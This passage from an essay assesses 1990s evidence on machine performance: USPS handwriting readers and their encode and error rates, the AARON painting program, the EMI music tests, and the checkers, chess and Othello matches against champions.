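The Postal Service set out its plans for automatic readers in *Additional Remote Computer Read (RCR) Decision Analysis Requests* (USPS, 1991) and in further requests up to 1995. In 1992 and 1993 it tested machines from nine contractors on letters that the ordinary print readers had rejected. The machines read the whole address on about 15% of the images and part of it on another 46%.

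The machines could finish only one letter in seven, but partial readings of other letters also saved some typing, and together these cut the work at the encoding centres by about a quarter. The Postal Service calculated that 29 readers would cost $9.4 million and save at least 2.4 million hours of typing a year once they were all running. At the $20 an hour it expected to pay, those hours would cost $48 million. It therefore made sense to install the machines while people still had to finish most of the letters, so the date of first use is poor evidence of when machines could read as well as people.

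The first readers went into service in the autumn of 1995, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Phase I Remote Encoding Center Consolidation* (2000). At first they read only 2% of handwritten addresses, according to an article by Tanton of Lockheed Martin in Mailing Systems Technology.

CEDAR's software first handled live mail in Tampa, Florida, in 1996. *Integration of hand-written address interpretation technology into the United States Postal Service* (Srihari and Kuebert, 1997) describes how it fitted into the existing readers. Tanton reports that the handwritten rate quickly reached 23% once the software went to all sites. Lockheed Martin then brought in Parascript, a handwriting-recognition company in Boulder, Colorado, under a contract that gave the suppliers a share of the Postal Service's savings. By 1998 the rate was 52%, slightly above the expected 50%.

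Kubert gave Mayer almost the same figure, 53%, in July 1999, which is useful support because Tanton's company had an interest in telling a good story. The Postal Service was then starting an upgrade worth up to $153.8 million for 255 readers, with bonuses for read rates above 75% and for fewer errors. Its goal was to read 80% of handwritten addresses by 2001. Tanton gives the target date for 80% as 2004, so the goal had probably slipped, but he adds that the machines passed the target.

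| Date | Handwritten addresses read | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2% | Mailing Systems Technology |
| February 1997 | 10% to 14% | Associated Press |
| During 1997 | 23% | Mailing Systems Technology |
| 1998 | 52% | Mailing Systems Technology |
| July 1999 | 53% | Mayer |
| Mid-2000s | 89% | Mailing Systems Technology |

Mayer also reports a 2% rate for 1997, which doesn't fit the other rates. It is probably the rate of the old software, which some sites were still using at the start of that year.

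### Handwritten letters and all letters

Srihari and Setlur report that the readers' encode rate rose from 35% in 1996 to 90% in 2004. These figures cover all the mail that went to the readers, including printed addresses that earlier machines had failed to read, so the 35% is not directly comparable with the 53% for handwriting in 1999.

The 35% is also doubtful in itself. Tanton gives exactly this figure as the rate for machine-printed addresses in 1995, and so does Tech Monitor, in a report on a later upgrade. The Postal Service estimated in 1992 that 65% of the images for the readers would be handwritten and 35% printed. With that mix, it is possible to work out what the rate for all letters should have been:

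- In 1995, with 2% of handwriting and 35% of print, the readers would have encoded 14% of all letters. This is close to the 15% in the earlier trials.
- With the first national version of CEDAR's software, at 23% of handwriting and the same rate for print, they would have encoded 27%.
- At the time of Tech Monitor's report, with 86% of handwriting and 93% of print, they would have encoded 88%.

The last result agrees well with the 90% figure for 2004. The first two suggest that the 35% figure for 1996 was the rate for print, and that somebody later mistook it for the rate for all mail. If so, the machines started from a lower rate and improved more than Srihari and Setlur's figures indicate. The mix of mail may have changed, but it would have had to be nearly all print to give 35% in 1995.

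It is also unclear how much of the address the machine had to read. In tests before October 1991, prototypes found the five-digit ZIP code on over 35% of handwritten letters. Four years later, machines in service read 2% of handwritten addresses. It is more likely that the later figure counts only complete addresses, down to the street and number, than that the technology got worse. A ZIP code gets a letter to the right post office, but someone there still has to sort it for the carrier.

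### Error rates

Encode rates mean little without error rates, and few error rates have been published. Srihari and Setlur, Tanton and Mayer all report how much mail the machines read, but not how much of it they read wrongly. The 1999 contract rewarded fewer errors, and USPS later promised in a press release to cut the error rate by up to 50%, but it didn't give the starting rate, so the resulting rate is unknown. According to one account, CEDAR's software sorted 45% of handwritten mail at a 2% error rate after some early improvements. The account gives no date and doesn't make clear whether the 2% is a share of all letters or of those sorted. If it is a share of all letters, more than 4% of the sorted letters were wrong.

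A better measure of human accuracy comes from the first 25 sites, which ran without automatic readers. Typists there missorted an average of 2% of letters in 1993 and 1994, against a target of 3%. This is a fair benchmark for an average trained worker because the typists saw the whole range of difficult mail, not only what a machine had rejected. They handled 650 to 750 images an hour, or about one every five seconds.

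By this standard, the machines had not clearly reached human level in 2004. They were faster than typists, but they left a tenth of the letters to people, and without an error rate for the rest, nobody can tell whether they made fewer mistakes than a typist would have on the same mail.

The Postal Service had the means to measure the machine's error rate. Lawson of the Postal Service and his colleagues at CEDAR proposed a test on a million handwritten images from at least 120 plants. People would establish the correct answer for 100,000 of them. If the machine encoded half of these and got 1% of that half wrong, chance would shift the measured error rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. This would be much more precise than the measurement Chaaban and Scheessele got from four students reading ZIP codes.

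The correct answer can change over time as the Postal Service adds streets and redraws ZIP codes, so the machine and the people checking it must use the database from the same date. Lawson and colleagues saved time by having CEDAR's own program suggest an answer, which a person then confirmed or corrected. But people tend to accept a plausible suggestion, and every wrong answer they accept makes the program look more accurate than it is.

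### How much work people still did

The reading machines reduced typing, as intended. Srihari and Setlur report that manual keying fell from 24 billion pieces a year in 1996 to 6 billion in 2004. Remote encoding centres also fell from a peak of 55 in 1998 to 15 in 2005, and USPS's *Postal Operations* announced that three more would close in 2006.

Each centre handled about 440 million pieces a year at the start and 400 million at the end, so the Postal Service closed centres roughly in step with the fall in work.

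The encode rates fit the keying figures less well. People key the pieces that the machines fail to encode. If the machines encoded 35% at first, the 24 billion pieces people keyed were the remaining 65% of about 37 billion. If the volume of mail stayed constant, a 90% encode rate in 2004 would have left 3.7 billion pieces to key, but the reported figure is 6 billion, about 60% more. The gap is wider if the machines encoded only 27% at first, because the total would then be about 33 billion, leaving 3.3 billion to key in 2004.

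Growth in volume explains part of the gap. Tanton says the readers processed about 47 billion pieces a year by the mid-2000s, and a tenth of that is 4.7 billion. For growth alone to raise that tenth to 6 billion, the readers would have had to process 60 billion pieces a year.

USPS noted in 2005 that the centres were also receiving new images from machines for parcels and for redirecting the mail of people who had moved, while the number of letter images kept falling. If the 6 billion includes this work, it overstates how many letters the readers failed on. Partial readings could also inflate the figure, because a letter might count as encoded once the machine had found the ZIP code and still go to a typist for the street.

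The starting figure of 24 billion pieces may also have the wrong date. It is surprisingly large for 1996, because the Postal Service did not finish installing the system until July 1997. The 1995 plan expected the complete network to barcode about 33 billion letters a year, with readers that cut the typing by a quarter, leaving just under 25 billion letters to type. The 24 billion therefore looks more like a figure for the finished network than for 1996.

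Human work fell substantially, by a factor of four, but the encode rates alone imply a factor of six and a half. A forecast of the remaining jobs based on the 90% rate would have been too low. The rate measures only the share of letters fed to the machine that it encodes, while staffing also depends on how many letters there are and what else people can usefully do with the same equipment.

The remaining work required thousands of people. At 750 pieces an hour, 24 billion pieces take 32 million hours, or about 18,000 people working full time for a year. That is fairly close to the 22,000 workers the Associated Press reported in early 1997, some of whom worked part time. Six billion pieces take 8 million hours, or about 4,500 full-time workers. At $20 an hour, the annual bill would have fallen from $640 million to $160 million, ignoring any rise in wages.

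The Postal Service had always regarded the centres as temporary. In March 1999 its managers planned to close nine of them, and the first, in Hayward, California, closed that September. But John Rapp, the vice president for field operations, told Mayer that the centres might never become obsolete, because there could always be some mail that computers could not read.

### What the service rates measure

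Some of the last unread tenth was difficult handwriting that only a person could make out, but Srihari and Setlur's list of typical failures also includes missing parts of addresses and letters that had slipped behind the window of the envelope. Better reading can't recover a street name that isn't visible. They also give the example of a letter to John Doe at 123 Main St., in a town that has both a 123 Main St. North and a 123 Main St. South. Even if a machine reads every character of that address correctly, it can't tell from the address alone where to send the letter. The Postal Service planned to solve this with a commercial database of residents' names, which would show which house was John Doe's and so raise the encode rate without any improvement in reading handwriting.

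The same is true of much of the earlier success. The lexicon supplied knowledge that the program lacked, and the Postal Service could provide it only because it already had a list of practically every valid answer. No such list exists for what people write to their relatives. The word matcher in the invented example, which had a 1% chance of confusion with 12 possible streets, would therefore be useless on the greeting in a birthday card, even though the handwriting is the same as on the envelope. The 89% read rate for addresses is almost no guide to how many words of the card the same program could read.

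The selection of mail, by contrast, lowered the remote readers' success rate. Large mailers printed their own barcodes, and the ordinary print readers took the clearest printed addresses, so the remote readers received only what was left. In the 1994 plan, the system that included both the remote readers and the typists would apply only about 28% of the barcodes at its sites. The rate for print could be as low as 35% in 1995, thirty years after machines began sorting printed mail, because the remote readers received only printed addresses that another machine had just failed to read. The rate could also fall without any change in the remote readers' software, since improving the ordinary readers left fewer easy letters for the later stage. The Postal Service made such an improvement in 1997, with an address finder and word recogniser from the research institute SRI. SRI's *Postal address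 recognition* claims that this upgrade improved sorting rates by up to 12 percent.

Human typists also affected the machine's encode and error rates by making it cheaper to refuse a letter. At $20 an hour and 750 pieces an hour, having a person type in an address cost less than 3 cents. Sending a letter to the wrong city cost more, because someone had to notice the mistake and sort the letter again, and the customer might complain. With typists available, it therefore made sense to have the machine refuse addresses it was unsure of. Without them, the best alternative for a refused letter would have been sorting by hand, which according to USPS cost more than $55 per thousand letters, against about $5 by machine. It would then have made sense to let the same software guess more often, which would have raised both its encode rate and its error rate.

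In 1992 the Postal Service considered running without typists. Its plan relied on contract typists at about $13 an hour, but the postal workers' union had challenged the use of contractors, and postal employees would have cost twice as much. The Postal Service concluded at first that machines alone might justify most of the equipment, at a return of 15% a year instead of 35%, but noted that such a system would lose the people who could catch the machines' mistakes. By 1994 it had decided that automatic readers could not justify the investment by themselves. An agreement with the union in November 1993 had cut the cost of postal employees to about $20 an hour, mainly by using temporary staff. The Postal Service kept the typists and added the automatic readers two years later.

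## Work shown to the public: the paintings of AARON

Harold Cohen's program AARON painted pictures in Boston in 1995. A painting has no correct answer to check it against, so nobody could count AARON's failures the way the Postal Service could count the letters its machines failed to read. The evidence is Cohen's account of how the program worked, the museum's records of the exhibition, and a long argument over who made the paintings.

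Cohen was already a well-known painter when he represented the United Kingdom at the Venice Biennale in 1966. Two years later he moved to the University of California, San Diego, where a graduate student, Jef Raskin, taught him to program with punched cards, according to the Computer History Museum's *Harold Cohen and AARON*.

### From scribbles to figures

Cohen wanted to know the minimum a set of marks needs to work as an image. His answer, in *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter* (Cohen, 1994), was that viewers must believe somebody made the marks on purpose. The first versions of AARON could do little more than tell closed shapes from open ones and a figure from its background. But each new line depended on what the program had already drawn, which gave the drawings a freehand look that people didn't expect from a machine.

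In 1980 Harold Cohen studied how young children scribble, especially the moment when the line moves outwards and encloses the rest. His attempts to simulate this failed, but they led him to a method that AARON used from then on. The program first drew a rough core figure and then traced a line around it. These shapes looked much more like real things. AARON drew the Statue of Liberty in 1985, athletes a year later, and then figures among plants.

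These people were flat, like cutouts standing in a scene. The thighs of a seated figure came out short because a rule said to draw them short, and the program had no way of placing an arm across a body. Cohen therefore rebuilt the figures in three dimensions, and AARON first used the new version in 1988. It made a picture in five steps:

1. The program chose a general posture, such as "seated", and filled in the details from ranges of values that Cohen had set. What mattered most was where the torso's centre of gravity lay in relation to the feet. A figure whose weight is ahead of its feet seems to be moving.
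2. It assembled the body from points, each with three coordinates measured from a joint. Cohen had taken these measurements from large medical illustrations of the skeleton. The points marked joints and muscle attachments inside the body, so AARON had no information about skin or any other surface.
3. It placed an imaginary eye in the scene and projected the points onto a flat picture, as in Renaissance perspective.
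4. It joined the projected points of each body part to make the core figure.
5. It traced an outline around each core figure.

Every improvement took Cohen a lot of work. In 1991 he programmed AARON to leave out parts of an outline, so that a shoulder would run smoothly into an arm. This needed a slightly different core figure for each range of viewing angles, and he found the work so tedious that he stopped after the more or less frontal views. In 1992 he spent almost two months on heads and faces to produce a likeness of the poet Jerome Rothenberg for a book cover. The number of points grew from a few dozen to several hundred, and the program could then vary them to generate new faces.

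### How nearer parts hide farther ones

AARON could not erase a line, so it drew the nearest parts first. It kept a grid of 1,280 by 1,024 cells, about 1.3 million in all, with one cell for each dot on the workstation's screen. When it finished an outline, it marked all the free cells inside as belonging to that part, and later parts could use only the cells that were left. For example, if an arm drawn first occupies cells 4 to 6 of a row and the torso behind it would cover cells 2 to 9, the torso gets only cells 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, and the arm appears to lie in front.

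This works only if the program knows which part is nearer. Most graphics software could work that out by comparing surfaces, but AARON had only scattered points, so Cohen wrote a large set of if-then rules. Many of them concern the arms, because the hands move around more than any other part of the body. In a simplified example that he gives for a figure facing the viewer, the left arm hides the torso if four conditions hold:

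- the left wrist is closer to the viewer than the left elbow,
- the left elbow is closer than the left shoulder,
- the left wrist is to the right of the left shoulder in the picture, and
- the left wrist is no higher than the right shoulder.

"Left" must mean the left of the picture here. A person facing the viewer has their own left arm on the picture's right, and a wrist farther right would be outside the body.

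These invented positions, in centimetres, describe someone holding a forearm across the stomach:

| Point | Distance from the viewer | Position from the left | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left shoulder | 300 | 40 | 140 |
| Left elbow | 285 | 35 | 115 |
| Left wrist | 270 | 55 | 112 |
| Right shoulder | 300 | 80 | 140 |

The wrist is nearer than the elbow (270 versus 285), and the elbow is nearer than the shoulder (285 versus 300). The wrist is also to the right of the left shoulder (55 versus 40) and below the right shoulder (112 versus 140). All four conditions hold, so AARON draws the arm before the torso. If the hand moves out to the side, to position 20, the third condition fails. If it goes behind the back, the first fails. If it is raised to 160, the fourth fails, and AARON needs other rules to decide the order because the hand may now be in front of the face.

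The full set of rules was longer, because the upper arm, forearm and hand can each hide something different, and a figure facing left or right needs other rules.

### Colour rules for a program that could not see

By 1986 Cohen thought it odd that AARON could produce endless original drawings but he still had to colour them himself. The Computer Museum's *AARON, the Robotic Artist Premieres in Color* (1995) quotes him asking in 1989 how he could possibly teach the program to colour before he died.

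A painter puts two colours side by side, looks at them and adjusts them. AARON kept a full record of its picture but couldn't see it, so Cohen needed rules that worked without sight. He had used colour all his life, yet he couldn't put into words what he did. Books on colour theory explained how to measure colour and how people perceive it, but offered almost nothing on how to use it. The little guidance available came from artists such as Josef Albers, and Cohen thought it too closely tied to particular images. For example, a green that works in one of Albers's squares has a quite different effect on a face.

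Cohen found a way forward in something he had told his painting students for years, that a colour's brightness matters more than its hue. Suppose a picture has a face at a brightness of 80 out of 100, a wall at 55 and a sweater at 30. Neighbouring areas then differ by at least 25 points, so the viewer can tell them apart whatever hues the program picks. Cohen could therefore begin with rules about brightness and leave the hues largely to chance. By the end of 1992, he considered AARON a "modestly able colorist" on the screen.

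Cohen then added rules for sets of colours he called colour chords. The colours in a chord have a chosen arrangement in a space where similar colours lie close together, such as three hues evenly spaced around the colour circle. Cohen required them to stay vivid as they became lighter or darker. Other rules applied to particular objects. AARON never painted a face green, and if it painted a sweater red, it would probably not use red for the background (Cohen and Cohen).

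Cohen told a different story in a lecture, *Driving the Creative Machine* (Orcas Center, 2010). He said the breakthrough came in the mid-1980s, when he realised, just after an IBM computer had beaten Kasparov at chess, that a program need not work as a person does. But IBM's Deep Blue won its match in 1997, more than four years after AARON began colouring pictures, so that win can't have led to the breakthrough. The 1994 account is more reliable because he wrote it within two years of the events.

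### Filling a shape with a brush

To colour a drawing on a screen, the program goes through the grid once, row by row, looks up which part of the drawing each cell belongs to, and lights the cell in that part's colour. Cohen found this method boringly mechanical. He wanted large paintings on paper that would last, so he built a machine with brushes.

The machine could not use the colours from the screen. A screen mixes coloured light, so adding more makes the result brighter, whereas each dye in a mixture filters some light out. Cohen could translate only about half of AARON's colours into his dyes, so he gave up translating them and wrote new rules for the dyes. The dyes also behaved in ways he did not expect. One dye that looked a vivid forest green in the pot dried to a dull green with yellow edges.

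The shapes were harder still. In the row of cells described above, the arm splits the torso into two patches, and a leafy plant can split the wall behind it into dozens. AARON had to find all the patches of one part, give them the same colour and plan a brush path through each, whether long, lobed or ring-shaped, without leaving an edge to dry while it worked elsewhere. Cohen expected this to take two or three weeks, but it took most of a year, and he called it the hardest single problem in his twenty years of programming.

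Cohen was wrong in both directions. The colouring he had feared he might not live to see was working on a screen within four years, and a job that looked routine took more than ten times as long as he had planned. He knew the program better than anyone, so his errors are a reason to be careful with anyone's estimate of how long the next step will take.

### The exhibition in Boston

AARON made its first painting for the museum live on the television programme *Today* on March 31, 1995, and the exhibition opened the next day. The catalogue and the museum's newsletter both give May 29 as the closing date, but in 2017 the Computer History Museum gave it as May 9, which probably left out a digit. May 29 is almost certainly right, because the newsletter also announced an online auction of the paintings from May 22.

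At one painting a day, the exhibition would have produced 59 works, or about 50 if the machine did not run on Mondays, when the museum was normally closed. According to the Computer Museum, AARON composed drawings on a workstation each night. In the morning Cohen chose one and sent it to a second computer, which controlled the painting machine. The machine mixed its own dyes and took three or four hours to cover about 25 square feet of paper.

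A painting from that May shows an orchid-like plant in a red pot. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *AARON Paint System painting, name unknown*, gives its size as 65 by 52 inches, or 23.5 square feet, which agrees well with the newsletter. It also lists a reserve price of $2,000, the lowest bid the museum would accept, for each painting in the auction.

Cohen wrote in 1994 that AARON made its pictures without his intervention. This is true of each individual picture. He told his interviewer for the catalogue that he never altered a drawing and had never given himself a way to, though he changed the program if he disliked the direction its drawings took. But choosing the day's drawing was also a contribution, and potentially a large one. If only one drawing in ten were good enough to exhibit, and AARON produced 30 in a night, the chance of at least one good drawing each morning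 would be 96%. The public would see good work nearly every day, even though most of AARON's drawings would not be good enough to exhibit.

### Who made the paintings

The museum's newsletter presented Cohen as the artist, advertising the works as "signed Cohen paintings". Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, was less certain who deserved the credit. She wrote in Discover in 1996 that one could credit Cohen, because AARON did only what he had programmed it to do, or the machine, because it physically made the pictures and he couldn't predict them.

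In 1994, Cohen called AARON an "existence proof" that machines can do some things that people had assumed required thought, which is all a milestone requires. He did not think it proved that machines could think, be creative or be aware of themselves.

Cohen expected opposition from critics of AI such as the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle and the mathematician Roger Penrose. He thought they would argue that programs can't make art because art requires self-awareness, which programs lack. His reply was that this is a definition, not an argument. He has a point, because anyone who defines art this way can accept every fact about AARON's pictures and still refuse to call them art. But this is Cohen's summary of the critics' position, and a critic could instead make a testable claim, that work made without self-awareness will be worse in some way that viewers notice. To test that,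 viewers would have to compare pictures without knowing who made them.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, defines creativity as the ability to generate new and valuable ideas, and distinguishes three ways of doing it: combining familiar ideas, exploring what the rules of an existing style allow, and changing the rules. She classes AARON's work as exploration. This fits Cohen's account well, since AARON produced any number of pictures within its rules, but Cohen made every change to the rules, such as adding three-dimensional figures or colour. Boden does not consider this a failing, because most professional artists and scientists also spend most of their time exploring. She thinks the question of whether a computer could "really" be creative is philosophical and has no clear answer.

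Boden also quotes Cohen's later remark that he was a first-class colourist but AARON was a world-class one. She compares AARON with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned to beat Samuel. The comparison is weak because the rules of checkers determine who wins, while Cohen was the only judge of his own program.

His remark was about a later version. The colour rules used in Boston had grown into a long list, and changing one often spoiled something elsewhere. Some time after he had replaced the painting machine with a large printer, he woke one morning with an idea for a much simpler method and tried it. Half an hour later AARON was producing images that he thought were just as good and much more varied. Larry Wos had also woken up with his idea for faster arithmetic in theorem provers.

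By early 2009 AARON no longer needed Cohen's help with colour. In the 2010 lecture he argued that the creativity lay in the dialogue between him and the program, not in either of them alone. He had carried on this dialogue for decades by adjusting the program in response to its pictures. In mid-2010 he began painting by hand again, after leaving the colouring to AARON for more than ten years. Sundararajan reports in *Harold Cohen and AARON* that Cohen did so partly because he needed this dialogue. In early 2016, a few months before he died, he was colouring AARON's images with his fingers on a touch screen.

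AARON took over colour in 1995, but its creator, Harold Cohen, later took back part of the work even though the program could still do it. This rarely happens with sorting mail, which nobody wants to do for its own sake, but it can easily happen in art. The share of work that people do is therefore a poor measure of what an art program can do.

According to Right Click Save, an online art magazine, Cohen thought a program would be creative by itself only if it developed new ways of representing the world, slowly and on the basis of its own long history, as artists do. Producing attractive images was not enough. He never claimed that AARON had met this standard, but he called his dialogue with it an example of machine creativity, "albeit a small one".

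### What an exhibition can't measure

Boden (2010) claims in *The Turing test and artistic creativity* that AARON passed an artistic version of the Turing test "in a relatively strong form". A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if people who exchange typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. For art, Boden asks whether a work is indistinguishable from a person's "and/or" whether people see as much aesthetic value in it (quoted in *Who Is an Artist in AI Era*). A program could pass one of these two tests and fail the other.

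The Boston exhibition could not settle either of them. Visitors watched a robot arm at work, so they had no need to guess who had made the picture. For years Cohen had hoped people would be unable to tell AARON's work from a human artist's, but in 1995 he said he preferred pictures that seemed to come from an intelligence that had not grown up human. If AARON had achieved this, people could have told its work from a human's, and it would have failed the first test by doing what Cohen wanted.

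People who know that a machine made a picture may rate its aesthetic value higher for its novelty or lower out of prejudice. Its price also reflects more than aesthetic value. Someone who paid $2,000 at the auction got a large painting, Cohen's signature, a souvenir of a historic event and the satisfaction of supporting a museum.

Cohen insisted that AARON's work should stand on equal terms with art made by hand. Major galleries did show it, which is good evidence that curators found it worth exhibiting. But nobody compared its quality with that of human painters' work in a blind test, where judges don't know who made each piece. For a fair comparison, Cohen and AARON could each have coloured copies of the same drawings, chosen at random from a night's output, and judges could have said which version of each drawing they preferred. Researchers have since run blind tests on modern image generators,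 including Gajewska (2025) in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*.

### EMI and the Bach test

A blind comparison was easier to arrange in music, because a pianist can play a program's piece and a composer's piece in the same way. David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, started his program EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence, often called Emmy) in 1981, when he was stuck on an opera. EMI wrote new pieces in the style of composers whose works he had entered. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence challenges what it means to be creative*, most AI researchers rejected the idea of creative machines, but a field of research gradually grew up around Cohen and Cope.

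In *Recombinant Music*, Cope traces the idea to the musical dice games of Haydn and Mozart, in which players assembled new pieces from existing fragments. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter summarised the method as "chop up" and "reassemble". In *Sounds Like Bach*, he writes that EMI followed two main constraints when it reassembled the fragments. Each voice had to flow from one fragment to the next much as it did in the originals, and each fragment had to have a position in the new piece similar to its original one.

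A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both constraints matter. Suppose a composer wrote ten pieces of eight bars each. If each bar can only be reused in its original position, there are 100 million possible pieces. If only two of the ten candidates for each next bar also continue the melody smoothly, there are ten choices for the first bar and two for each of the other seven, which leaves 1,280 pieces. Ten of these are the originals, which the program must avoid copying. The rest are new, and every bar and every join sounds like the composer. EMI's real methods were much more elaborate.

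The best-known test took place at the University of Oregon. An essay by Vogt, Murray and Tong dates it to October 1997, and Garcia (2015) describes the design in *Algorithmic Music*. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach, one by Bach himself, one by EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music at the university. Asked to decide which was which, the audience took EMI's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's. Larson told the New York Times he found this very disconcerting.

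Garcia credits Hofstadter with organising the test, while Vogt and his co-authors write that Larson challenged the program; both may be true. EMI had troubled Hofstadter since the spring of 1995, when he found one of its mazurkas in a book by Cope and played it at his piano. He had loved Chopin all his life and was sure that nobody could fool him, but the piece struck him as new, expressive and unmistakably like Chopin. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he had scorned the idea that a cheap music box might soon produce new works by Chopin or Bach.

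He saw three possible explanations, all of which depressed him: Chopin was shallower than he had thought, or music was, or the human mind was. He could accept that people are machines, but he worried that such simple machinery might be enough to produce music that moved him deeply. He also admitted that he would have paid EMI little attention if he had only read how it worked, because its principles did not seem new or even very promising. Judging a program only by its method can therefore lead even an expert to underestimate its results.

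In a press release from UC Santa Cruz (1996), Hofstadter suggested that EMI lacked a "motivating core" that people gain from a lifetime of experience. Cope did not think creativity needed anything so deep, and told Garcia, "Creativity is simple; consciousness, intelligence, those are hard."

The Oregon test is weaker evidence than it sounds. It used only one piece from each source, so the result may reflect those three pieces more than EMI, Larson and Bach in general. Garcia also doesn't report the vote counts, which matter because a narrow win would mean only that the audience couldn't tell the pieces apart, while a landslide would mean that EMI's piece matched their idea of Bach better than Bach's did. Even if every listener had guessed at random, EMI's piece would have had about a one in three chance of getting the most votes as the real Bach.

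Hofstadter's lectures provide a broader, though informal, sample. He regularly played his audiences a handful of short pieces by Bach and EMI and asked them to vote. About two thirds usually identified the real Bach. In a choice between two pieces, one would expect this result if a third of the listeners could tell the difference and the rest guessed. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory teachers mistook an EMI mazurka for Chopin and the Chopin for the computer's work, though this was again a single pair of pieces.

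Selection matters here, as it did in Boston. EMI could produce music in bulk, and Cope put 5,000 of its Bach-style chorales on his website. If someone with a trained ear picks the best of many pieces for a test, the test measures the quality of EMI's best work. A fair test of the program alone would use pieces drawn at random.

Using a human pianist for all three pieces was a good design choice. Cope's first album of EMI's music had used a mechanically operated piano, and the first three reviews complained of stiffness, which was a criticism of the playing rather than the composition. Having Kerner play every piece avoided that problem. But if she knew which piece was which, she may have unintentionally given clues.

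Even if the result is reliable, it shows only that EMI matched or beat one expert, Larson, at writing a short piece in the style of Bach. Hofstadter took some comfort from the fact that EMI needed the works of Bach, who had to develop the style himself. The Independent quoted an earlier remark by Stravinsky, who expected that once a computer had measured the characteristics of his music, he would "try to do something different". EMI could have imitated the new style too, but only after Stravinsky had written enough music in it for Cope to enter.

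## Matches against champions, and whether a narrow victory says anything general

The rules of a game determine who has won, whereas nobody could score AARON's paintings. Between 1992 and 1997, three programs played matches against the world's best human players of checkers, chess and Othello.

| Match | Games | Program won | Program lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook v. Marion Tinsley, August 1992 | 39 | 2 | 4 | 33 |
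| Chinook v. Derek Oldbury, April 1994 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Chinook v. Don Lafferty, July 1994 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Chinook v. Tinsley, August 1994 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Chinook v. Lafferty, August 1994 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Chinook v. Lafferty, January 1995 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| Deep Blue v. Garry Kasparov, February 1996 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Deep Blue v. Kasparov, May 1997 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Logistello v. Takeshi Murakami, August 1997 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

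### How the programs chose a move

All three programs looked ahead and scored the positions they reached. A program can rarely search to the end of a game, so it stops after a certain number of turns and applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by adding up features such as the pieces each side has left. It then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks their best move. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black's best reply to A leaves White with a score of +1. If the first reply to B that the program checks leaves White at −3, the program can drop B at once, because Black's other replies can't make B any better for White. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, dates from the 1950s. With thirty legal moves per turn, there are 810,000 possible sequences for the next four turns, and at best pruning cuts the number the program has to check to about 1,800.

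Chinook added a table of solved endings, which by 1994 held the exact result (win, loss or draw) for 148 billion positions with at most eight pieces on the board. Its searches reached these positions so early that it could usually work out a game's result within the first ten moves. At that year's US championship, officials used the table to declare a draw in a game Tinsley was trying to win. Chinook's evaluation function was much more old-fashioned. It had about two dozen main parts, and Schaeffer's team set their weights by hand after automatic methods had done worse.

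Deep Blue's main addition was speed, which came from hundreds of special chess chips. Logistello ran on an ordinary PC and examined about 160,000 positions a second, less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Logistello's strength came from learning. A statistical procedure set more than a million weights from example positions, and the program built its library of openings by playing against itself. Michael Buro did not change those openings because he was "a lousy Othello player", according to the organisers' *Frequently asked questions about the match*.

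Both programs still looked about thirteen half-moves ahead. An Othello player has about 10 legal moves per turn and a chess player about 35, so chess has about 12 million times as many sequences of thirteen half-moves. Ideal pruning reduces this ratio to roughly its square root, about 3,400, not far from the 1,250-fold difference in speed.

### A checkers title won by forfeit

Tinsley lost only five games between 1950 and his title match with Chinook in 1992, which he won by four wins to two. The rematch began on August 15, 1994, at The Computer Museum in Boston. After six draws in two days, Tinsley said he had slept badly and wanted to see a doctor. The next morning he told the organisers, "I resign the match and the title to Chinook", as Schaeffer (2019) recalled in *World Checkers Champion*. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and Tinsley died in April 1995.

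Even the planned length of the match is uncertain. Schaeffer says 20 games, but the sponsor, Silicon Graphics (1994), announced 30. Thirty is more likely, since the players were playing three games a day and the event was due to last eleven days. Twenty was the length of the replacement match against Don Lafferty, whom the organisers flew in after Tinsley withdrew.

Chinook took the title without winning a game against Tinsley that year. The six draws are very weak evidence of which player was stronger. In 1992, 33 of their 39 games were draws. If neither player had changed since then, there was a 37% chance of six draws in a row.

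Chinook's test match against Derek Oldbury that April is better evidence for the 1994 date. Oldbury was the official world champion because Tinsley had given up that title in 1991 to be free to play Chinook. The checkers federations then created a separate man-machine title. Chinook beat Oldbury by three wins to none, but nobody knows whether it could have beaten Tinsley, the best player.

Chinook's wider record was excellent. In 1994 and 1995 it lost 1 of 196 games against masters, grandmasters and other programs, compared with 7 of 99 in 1992. The American federation rated it at 2712, with Ron King next at 2632. With a gap of 80 points, the stronger player should score about 60%. But against Lafferty, who was rated slightly below King, Chinook scored only 51% over the 70 games in the table. Moravec's claim that Chinook had "consistently bested" the human champion since 1994 is too strong.

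### A narrow win at chess and a clear one at Othello

In February 1996, Deep Blue became the first machine to win a game in a match against a reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but he won the match 4–2. He played an improved version in May 1997. He won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and resigned the last after 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

The margin was very thin. Only three games had a winner, and an opponent exactly as strong as Kasparov would win at least two of the three half the time. Over the two matches, Kasparov led 6½ to 5½, though against two different versions of the machine. The 1997 match is good evidence that Deep Blue was close to his level, but weak evidence that it was better. Kasparov blamed his loss on human intervention in the machine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?*. Top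 players drew matches against other programs in 2002 and 2003, as MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* notes, so people could still compete with machines after 1997.

Murakami, an English teacher from Tokyo, had become Othello champion in 1996. He played Logistello in Princeton, New Jersey, with alternating colours and two hours per player per game. Logistello won all six games. *Othello man machine match* (Althoefer, 1997), a message posted during the match, gives the first three scores as 48–16, 48–16 and 38–26. If two players are equally strong and draws are rare, a given player wins all six games in about one match in 64. The Othello result was the clearest of the three and the least famous, and the prize money was $4,000, compared with $1.1 million for the chess.

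### What a match can measure

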